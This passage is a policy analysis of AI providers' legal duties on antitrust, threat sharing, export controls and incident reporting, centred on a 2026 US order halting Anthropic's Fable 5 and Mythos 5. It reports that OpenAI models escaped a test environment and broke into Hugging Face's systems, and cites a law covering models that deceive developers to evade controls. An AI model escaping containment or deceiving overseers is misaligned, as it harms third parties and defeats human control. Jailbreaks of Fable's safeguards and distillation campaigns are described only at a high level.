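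Companies have little official guidance on what antitrust law allows them to share. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and a formal opinion on a specific plan often takes months. In 2014, the two agencies said antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. A similar statement about AI would help, but it wouldn't protect companies from private lawsuits.

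Those lawsuits are a realistic worry. In September 2026, a suit accused four AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit gives a company's lawyers another reason to be nervous when engineers want to call a competitor, even though it wasn't about sharing threat information.

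A bill introduced in both houses of Congress in July 2026 would give companies a legal defence if they cooperate against serious AI security risks, including distillation by China that significantly threatens national security. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address such a risk. The sponsors' summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), lists Google among the bill's supporters and says that boycotts would stay illegal. It is therefore uncertain whether two providers could safely agree to ban the same reseller.

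The bill would also protect some agreements to delay new models, which makes it more controversial. Companies had already asked for permission to coordinate a slowdown. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned their sincerity (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called their request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

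Some think no antitrust exemption is necessary because existing law can already recognise narrow, genuine safety cooperation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) offered its contributors this position as one of two. The argument is more convincing for sharing a list of suspicious IP addresses than for agreeing to a joint delay. Congress could protect such sharing without deciding whether to protect joint delays, and that would probably be enough to let the Forum's members talk about countering distillation.

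### Should providers report more?

The security case for wider reporting is that no single company sees enough of the activity, as when Zhipu split a project between two providers. Victims of a break-in may not know about it until a provider tells them. Under the present system, a provider can also stay silent about a case that would embarrass it or upset a large customer.

The public can't easily check whether providers share their findings. Anthropic says that in each of its September cases it shared intelligence with authorities and partners "where appropriate". That phrase doesn't show how many cases reached an agency, which agency, or how long it took. Companies are also hard to compare because they use different names for the same groups and different measures of distillation. Anthropic counts exchanges, for example, while the agencies' advisory refers to billions of tokens.

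The civil-liberties objection to more reporting is that it would also give the government more information about people who have done nothing wrong. This is a particular problem with proxy resellers, whose accounts mix many customers' conversations. If an account uses a stolen key, its records may include the legitimate owner's work. Reporting could also give the government the personal data in the requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded.

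The 2015 law also lets the government use information shared for network defense in some fraud, espionage and trade secret cases. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the law because of its vague definitions and broad immunity for companies. A large reporting system for AI could create similar problems with more revealing material, since people tell chatbots about their health, politics and work.

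Government pressure on providers also raises a Fourth Amendment problem. The amendment generally doesn't restrict a search that a company makes for its own reasons, but it can apply if the company is acting for the government. The more precisely an agency tells providers what to look for and report, the stronger the argument that the search requires a warrant.

Providers could meet part of the security need by sending the government technical indicators first and withholding conversations and other data until a court orders their disclosure. This would work well when the threat is a malicious server, but badly in a case like the anti-torpedo system, where almost all the evidence was in the conversations themselves. Providers could also publish yearly totals of their referrals, broken down by agency and by how long after detection they were made. These totals would reveal very little to attackers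 and would help show whether providers are telling the government too little or too much.

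## The suspected Chinese access to Claude Mythos and the June 2026 export order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by turning both off for everyone. The best-documented reason for the order is that Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. One anonymous source gave another reason, that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. No public evidence confirms that suspicion, and Anthropic says the White House did not raise it in their talks.

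| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives a limited group of organisations access to Mythos |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive warns officials about Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June | Commerce issues its order and Anthropic shuts off both models |
| 13 June | Semafor reports the suspicion of Chinese access |
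| 26 June | Commerce lets more than 100 US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

### Amazon's warning

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When someone asks Fable for certain kinds of help with hacking or biology, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions, so Anthropic offered it only to selected members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defending software against attack. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 companies had access to Mythos through the programme in early June.

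Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether Amazon ran these tests on its own initiative or at the government's request.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor. It later found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same ones, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, this technique gave Chinese hackers nothing they couldn't get from a Chinese model.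 Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models it tested, so Amazon and the government could check the result.

Accounts also differ on how much warning Anthropic received. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior official told Politico that the government had spent hours "begging them" to cooperate. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes to pull Fable, and that nobody had previously told it of a national security threat. Both accounts could be partly true if officials spent the earlier calls discussing the jailbreak and set the deadline only at the end.

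### What Semafor reported about China

Citing one person familiar with the matter, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House had acted "partly over suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed" Mythos. He added that it was unclear which organisation this was, how it had gained access and how the White House had found out. The same day, Sacks publicly attributed the order to the jailbreak.

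This is a vague claim about what officials suspected. "China-linked" could describe an intelligence service, a private company or a reseller with Chinese customers. "Accessed" could mean one successful login or weeks of use.

Other outlets soon made the claim sound more definite. In Fortune, Nolan wrote that the group was suspected of using the jailbreak Amazon discovered, a detail Semafor had not reported. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) presents the suspicion as the reason for the order and says the group had accessed Mythos 5. Semafor had called the suspicion one of the reasons and had referred only to "Mythos", the name of a model that Anthropic first released in April.

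The version the group used matters because Mythos 5 had been out for only three days, while the April version had been in use for about two months. The order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If the group used the April version, the order did not cover it, which would be a strange omission if Chinese access was the main concern.

The order doesn't settle the question. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that the models would reach people working for military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. That warning is about what might happen, and it would make sense whether or not officials thought someone in China had already used Mythos.

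### Evidence since June

Nothing published since then has clearly confirmed or refuted the suspicion. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, also described a risk rather than an incident when he told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. This is some evidence against a large copying campaign, but it does not rule out other uses of either model in China, such as looking for flaws in a target's software. Anthropic can also report only what it has detected, and outsiders had already gained access in April, when the forum members reached Mythos through a contractor.

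In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) described Mythos as a model China could not access and privately feared. This is weak evidence against the suspected access, because an intelligence service that had access would keep it secret, and a private group might have had it without officials knowing.

The US has separately accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. The two matters are easy to confuse because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Someone could have copied many of Mythos 5's general abilities by distilling Fable, without a Mythos account, but Fable's safeguards would have made the hacking skills harder to copy.

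### How export law reached a hosted model

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has regularly sent such letters to chip companies about specific customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letters take effect without public rule-making. Kessler said they also don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

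The letter to Anthropic was much broader. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could access either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick cited a rule on exports for military intelligence in specified countries, including China and Russia, and a law that allows temporary controls on important emerging technologies.

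The order also covered people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals under the rule, so reports that the order limited the models to US citizens were slightly wrong. The order still covered many Anthropic employees, including people who might have helped to fix the problem.

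A rule about military intelligence in a few countries seems a poor basis for a ban on users in France or Canada. The best argument for the ban's breadth is that Chinese users often appear to be somewhere else, as Moonshot's did, though someone who can hide their country can probably hide their nationality too. The order was effective against covert users mainly because Anthropic shut off the models altogether.

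Anthropic did that because the order took effect immediately and it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Limiting access to American companies would not have solved the problem, because requests from their foreign employees and customers arrive through the same API keys as everyone else's.

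The shutdown also affected people who used the models for defence. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind.

### Is remote use an export?

Suppose the Shenzhen engineer sends Fable some faulty code through her reseller and gets a repaired version back. It is unclear what, if anything, Anthropic has exported. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three possibilities:

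- **The model weights.** These fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the provider's servers, so a control on weights would affect some of Anthropic's foreign employees and not the engineer.
- **The answer.** Export rules cover information needed to develop or use certain controlled items. Instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify, but an ordinary bug fix would not.
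- **Access to the model.** On this view, letting her use Fable is an export whatever she asks. The June order depended on this theory, which has the least support in earlier practice.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the case against treating access as an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, so there is no obvious release. If there was no release, Commerce had no authority under the deemed-export rule to restrict ordinary users inside the United States.

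Commerce could reply that distillation turns access into a transfer of technology. The essay answers with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code, so the essay argues that the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model count as a release.

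The analogy is good but not perfect. Distillation is no longer just a possibility, since Alibaba has already collected a vast number of Claude's answers. Collection on that scale looks much more like a transfer of technology than one bug fix does. This supports controlling large-scale copying, but the order applied equally to someone who asked Fable a single question.

Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available. But that exception is hard to reconcile with the argument about release, because if users never receive the model, Anthropic can't easily claim to have distributed it to the public.

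In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to people abroad who use controlled US technology remotely. Rozenshtein sees the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly cover such use. He still considers the legal basis for the June order plausible, and thinks its breadth depends on whether Fable's safeguards were really inadequate.

A lawsuit filed in Washington on 23 June, *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, challenged the order partly by arguing that cloud access is not a release. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. Whether cloud access counts as a release therefore remains unsettled for future models.

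### The partial release and the restoration

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable remained unavailable.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. It had a small number of known users, so the government could approve each organisation. It couldn't do that for Fable, which anyone in a supported country could sign up for.

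To restore access to Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If they found the old safeguards that strong, it is harder to see why the order was necessary.

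Commerce ended the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report any "malicious activity" it found, according to 9to5Mac. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Officials kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 even after the formal controls ended, because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could have it.

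### The effect on other releases

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the day Mythos 5 partly returned. At the government's request, the company initially offered the model only to a small group of partners whose details it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

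In principle, such reviews are voluntary. The president's executive order of 2 June, issued ten days before the order to Anthropic, created a framework for companies to give the government early access to powerful models, and said it did not authorise mandatory licensing. In the Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner argues that the two June releases turned voluntary review into licensing in practice, because companies had seen what could happen if they refused. Kessler's testimony supports him. Asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

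"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5. It is harder to say whether the term fits later releases, because the administration finalised the framework in August without publishing it. Conner wrote in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

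Conner and Anthropic both accept that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but Anthropic wants a transparent process set out in law. A limited launch makes access harder for resellers, but GPT-5.6's limited launch lasted less than two weeks, so it would have delayed users in China only briefly.

### What the government did not share

Anthropic was well placed to investigate any suspicion that a Chinese group had used Mythos. It could have compared each Glasswing member's requests with that member's normal work and looked for logins from unexpected places. It needed an account name, an IP address or at least a date to do this efficiently. Anthropic says the order gave no specific details of the government's concern, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Anthropic may have first heard of the China suspicion from Semafor's request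 for comment.

Officials may have kept quiet about the suspicion to protect an intelligence source, or because they distrusted Anthropic, which was suing the Pentagon at the time. The suspicion may also have been too weak to pass on, or less important to the decision than Semafor's source believed. Officials may have raised it after Anthropic's denial on 13 June, since the talks continued for more than two weeks. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", which could include covert access.

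If the suspicion was right and officials never explained it, the shutdown may have solved the problem only temporarily. A group using a Glasswing member's stolen login could have regained access when that member did.

Four House members, two from each party, asked Commerce on 18 June whether it had given Anthropic the facts behind its concern and a chance to respond. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asks for the factual basis for finding a military intelligence risk. They requested answers by 26 June, in a classified meeting if necessary.

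The commitments that ended the dispute mostly concern what Anthropic tells the government. Anthropic promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to give them its threat reports before publication. That early access may help explain why the agencies' September advisory on distillation came out two days before Anthropic's report.

Anthropic announced no matching government promise to tell it about suspected access to its models. In April, the White House had offered to share information about distillation, but that offer didn't clearly cover a group that used a model for hacking. An agency could often give Anthropic an IP address and a date to check against its records without revealing how it got them.

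## When the law requires a provider to notify the government

No US federal law in force in early December 2026 requires an AI provider to tell the government that someone abroad is misusing its API. Under federal law, a provider could discover a Chinese military laboratory among its users, close the account and tell nobody. Several laws do require reports about particular kinds of harm, break-in or lost data. An unusual case could fall under one of them, but most of the Chinese cases Anthropic has published probably would not.

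### What federal law requires

Companies in the United States generally have no duty to report crimes they notice. Congress has made exceptions, such as requiring online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it and banks to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. It has passed no similar law for foreign use of an AI model.

Sanctions law comes closest to requiring a provider to notify the government. A US company that holds property belonging to someone under blocking sanctions has ten business days to report it to the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Unused API credit might count as property. The Treasury has imposed such sanctions on some Chinese companies for hacking, so a provider that traced a prepaid account to one of them could have to file a report. But Chinese AI companies more often appear on the Commerce Department's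 Entity List, which restricts exports to them, or on the Pentagon's 1260H list, and neither list requires such a report. Just Security proposes full blocking sanctions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as the last of three stages of pressure. Those sanctions would also require providers to report any of these companies' money they found they were holding.

When the government lifted the June export order, Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity. This commitment applies only to Anthropic, and its force probably comes from the Commerce Department's ability to issue another order.

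Contracts can also require a company to notify the government. A company that holds certain defence information for the Pentagon usually has 72 hours to report a break-in that affects that information. A Chinese user who opens an ordinary account and asks questions has not committed that kind of break-in.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws that require frontier developers to report serious incidents. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

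The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

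None of these depends on who the user is or where they live. An incident counts as "catastrophic" only if it alone threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evaded its developer's or user's control.

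GTG-1002, the hacking campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, would almost certainly not have qualified, because people approved the main decisions and Anthropic described no damage near this scale.

SB 53 would not require a report if an intruder copied a frontier model's complete weights and took them to China, unless someone was hurt as a result. The part of the law that decides which employees get whistleblower protection uses a wider definition, which also covers access to weights that leads to property damage or loss. Even that definition doesn't count a fall in the value of the company's shares.

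California's AI safety law, SB 53, has already failed to cover one prominent incident. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said this fell below the state's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But these complaints concern models that misbehave. Even if the law covered the Hugging Face incident, providers could still have no duty to report a Chinese spy's use of a model that followed instructions.

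A California report can be short. It gives the date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. A provider could write one without disclosing any customer's conversations. The state does not release the reports in response to public-records requests but may share them with the federal government. Failure to report carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

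New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed those amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that New York gives developers 72 hours to report, while California gives them 15 days. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They must contain the same information as California's, and only the attorney general can sue over a violation, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

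New York nearly adopted a much broader reporting requirement. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required providers to report "unauthorized use of a frontier model", as well as theft of the weights, if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. A provider that found a military laboratory using its strongest model for weapons work might have had to report it. The amendments instead brought the law into line with California's.

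Illinois followed with its own law in 2026. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident from the time they have good reason to believe it occurred, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). Ordinary reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The core duties start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says the law covers "certain" unauthorised access to weights, which suggests that Illinois, like California, doesn't cover all such access.

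These laws may not last in their present form, because the Trump administration wants to replace them with a single federal law. If a federal reporting rule is at least as strict as SB 53, California can let developers follow that rule instead.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act may require a provider to report incidents that California law doesn't require it to report. The Act applies to providers that place their models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include the leading American models, must report relevant information about serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and may have to tell national authorities too.

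A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The Act's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply, turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines for a first report:

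| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. If the incident continues, the company sends updates at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

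The five-day category, which matters most here, covers stolen weights whether or not anyone was hurt. It could also cover a successful break-in that a user carried out with Claude. On that reading, Anthropic would have five days to report a campaign like GTG-1002. But the Act's own definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so a company could argue that a break-in counts only if it led to one of the harms in the definition.

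The fundamental-rights category raises a similar question about surveillance. Claude plainly threatened private citizens' rights by helping Chinese police single them out for control. But the definition also requires a breach of "obligations under Union law", which is doubtful here because the police, the targets and the harm were all outside the EU.

Reporting is mandatory, even though the Code is voluntary. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. GovAI notes that OpenAI told EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. California did not require a report of the same incident.

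### Laws about break-ins and personal data

The federal law most likely to change providers' reporting duties is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident to CISA, the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. These duties do not apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing the rule and sent it to the White House on 1 October 2026 for a review that was still pending on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

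It is uncertain whether CISA's final rule will cover AI providers. The 2024 proposal would cover most companies above a certain size in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology, so it would seem to include Anthropic and OpenAI. But Nicholas Andersen, a former cybersecurity official, told a House committee in 2025 that policymakers had not counted AI and cloud companies as critical infrastructure when they last reviewed the designations (The Washington Times, 2025). CISA may also have narrowed its proposal, as many commenters asked. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) treats the town halls CISA held on the rule in June as possible clues to the agency's thinking. The final text remains secret, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (Wiley).

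Even a rule that covers providers may not cover much misuse of their models. The proposal covers incidents that seriously affect the reporting company's own systems or data, including some that begin with a compromised supplier. If a Chinese group used Claude to break into a power company, the power company would have to report it, but Anthropic would not. If a company failed to report, CISA would first request information, then issue a subpoena, and the matter could end up in court.

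Public companies have a separate duty to their investors. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires a listed company to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The US attorney general can postpone the disclosure if it would seriously threaten national security or public safety.

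The rule covers Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, and it would cover Anthropic once the company goes public. An SEC filing can be a poor way to warn the government because it may contain little technical detail, and the people responsible for the incident can read it as soon as everyone else.

Distillation is hard to classify under this rule. The SEC defines an incident as an unauthorised occurrence on or through the company's systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. Using tens of thousands of false accounts is clearly unauthorised, but the system keeps working normally and gives the same kind of answers that every customer gets. Materiality may be easier to show. A company that tells investors that distillation helped its Chinese competitors catch up will struggle to argue that a campaign of 151 million exchanges was immaterial.

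All 50 states have data-breach laws to protect people whose personal information is stolen. In California, a company must notify affected residents within 30 days of discovering the breach, and must also send the attorney general a copy of the notice if it notifies more than 500 of them. The law covers only listed types of information, such as a name together with a Social Security number, or an email address with the password to an online account. Model weights and Claude's answers to a distiller's questions are not personal information. If malware on a customer's own computer steals an Anthropic login, the theft usually isn't a breach of Anthropic's systems.

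### Disclosure under export rules

The Commerce Department encourages but does not require companies to tell it when they think they may have broken export rules. Disclosure can reduce the penalty, while deliberately hiding a significant violation can increase it.

The provider first needs a reason to think that it broke the rules. While the June order was in force, serving Fable to a single foreign user could have been a violation. Without such an order, it is unclear whether remote use of a model counts as an export. A provider faces more legal risk if it keeps serving a customer after learning that the customer works for Chinese military intelligence, because US rules restrict support for such users even where an ordinary export would need no licence.

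These rules also fit stolen weights badly. Commerce issued a rule in January 2025 that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Even under such a rule, the thief would be the exporter, and the provider's main concern would be whether its own poor security had broken a licence condition.

### Four invented cases

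Suppose that an American provider, listed on the stock market and active in Europe, discovers these four cases in one week:

- **The researcher.** An engineer at a Chinese military institute has used a reseller's account to write radar simulation software.
- **The distillation campaign.** A Chinese AI company has collected 100 million exchanges through 5,000 accounts with false names. It paid its bills and broke into nothing.
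- **The vendor.** An outsider has used a stolen login from a testing company to reach a restricted model for three weeks. The outsider looked for flaws in common software. The provider has no sign that anyone has exploited them.
- **The weights.** An intruder has copied the complete weights of the provider's best model from its servers. Nobody has been hurt so far.

The table shows what each law would require. A question mark means the answer depends on an unsettled reading of the law or on a rule that isn't final.

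| Law, recipient and deadline | Researcher | Distillation | Vendor | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | No | No | No | Only if someone is hurt |
| New York, from January 2027: Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | No | No | No | Probably only if someone is hurt (?) |
| Illinois, from January 2028: emergency agency and attorney general, 72 hours | No | No | No | Some cases (?) |
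| EU: AI Office, 2 to 15 days | No | Probably not (?) | If it counts as a serious breach, 5 days (?) | Probably, 5 days (?) |
| CIRCIA, not yet in force: CISA, 72 hours | No | Probably not (?) | Depends on the final rule (?) | Probably (?) |
| SEC: public filing, 4 business days after finding the incident material | No | If it is an incident and material (?) | If material (?) | Almost certainly |
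| State breach laws: affected people and often the state, 30 days in California | No | No | Only if personal data was taken | Only if personal data was taken |
| Export rules: Commerce | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Sanctions rules: OFAC, 10 business days | If the provider holds a sanctioned party's money | Same | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The provider does not have to report the researcher's case to anyone unless the institute or the reseller is under sanctions. The researcher's work for a foreign military does not change this. If the researcher had been designing a weapon instead of simulating a radar, the answer in every row would be the same until the weapon, or the model's help with it, did serious harm.

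The distillation campaign is the largest of the four by volume, but it might require only one filing, a disclosure to shareholders, which an unlisted provider wouldn't have to make.

In the vendor's case, several companies might have notification duties. The testing company lost control of a login, so it may have to notify its own clients or report to CISA once the rule applies. Any EU duties also depend on whether the restricted model is on the EU market. A provider that offers a model only to selected American organisations could argue that the Act doesn't apply.

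The theft of a model's weights would produce the most reports, but under the law as of early December 2026, only the SEC filing and the report to the AI Office are likely to be compulsory. A US company could therefore have to tell its investors and a European regulator that its best model had been stolen before any law required it to tell an American security agency. In practice, the company would almost certainly call the FBI at once because it would want help. A legal duty would matter more for a company that feared for its reputation or share price, since it might be slower to call.

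### Voluntary programmes and the 2024 cloud rule

The president's executive order of June 2026 doesn't require providers to notify the government about state-linked users. It concerns access to models before release, and state-linked users normally appear after release. The unpublished framework written under the order may also include a request for reports of misuse, but the programme is voluntary, so providers would have no legal duty to comply.

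In October the White House and some leading AI companies made a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary step towards self-regulation that leaves some questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The government came closer to a compulsory system in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a "know your customer" rule for cloud computing. The rule would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, collecting each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. The companies would have had to make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report, within 15 days, a foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking.

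The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump issued the first in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added the training reports. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for those reports. The 2021 order still allows Commerce to require identity checks, but the department has not issued a final rule.

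The rule might not have helped much against resellers of Claude even if Commerce had finished it. It defined a cloud service as one on which the customer can run software of its own choice, and someone who sends questions to a hosted model isn't running their own software. The rule would have covered a distiller only if it also rented American servers to train its own model, and Chinese companies can train on servers elsewhere.

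A newer version could cover access to models directly. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for wider risk-based customer checks, which would presumably be stricter for a customer who wants advanced hacking or biology capabilities than for one who wants help with a spreadsheet. These checks would tell a provider more about its direct customers, but they would reveal a reseller's customers only if the reseller had to check them too. A transfer station that already ignores Chinese registration rules is unlikely to comply with a US requirement to check its customers.

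### Bills in Congress

Congress has focused more on punishing distillers than on collecting reports about them. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a sanctions bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, as part of a package of export-control bills (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft*). The bill places its main duties on the government. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it.

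A bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation attacks and bring companies together to discuss cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). This work could lead to a common way of describing a campaign, which would be useful whether or not reporting became compulsory.

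In November, after a seven-month investigation with the Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended more sharing of threat information and tougher consequences for companies that illicitly extract capabilities. The investigation was mainly about American companies' use of Chinese models, and investigators asked Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor for documents and briefings. The extraction of American capabilities was one part of the explanation for that use.

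A broader bill, the Great American AI Act, could eventually set a national standard for incident reports. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in June, according to Bracy. If Congress replaces the state laws with a weak federal one, providers could have fewer reporting duties than they do now.

### The case for a specific duty

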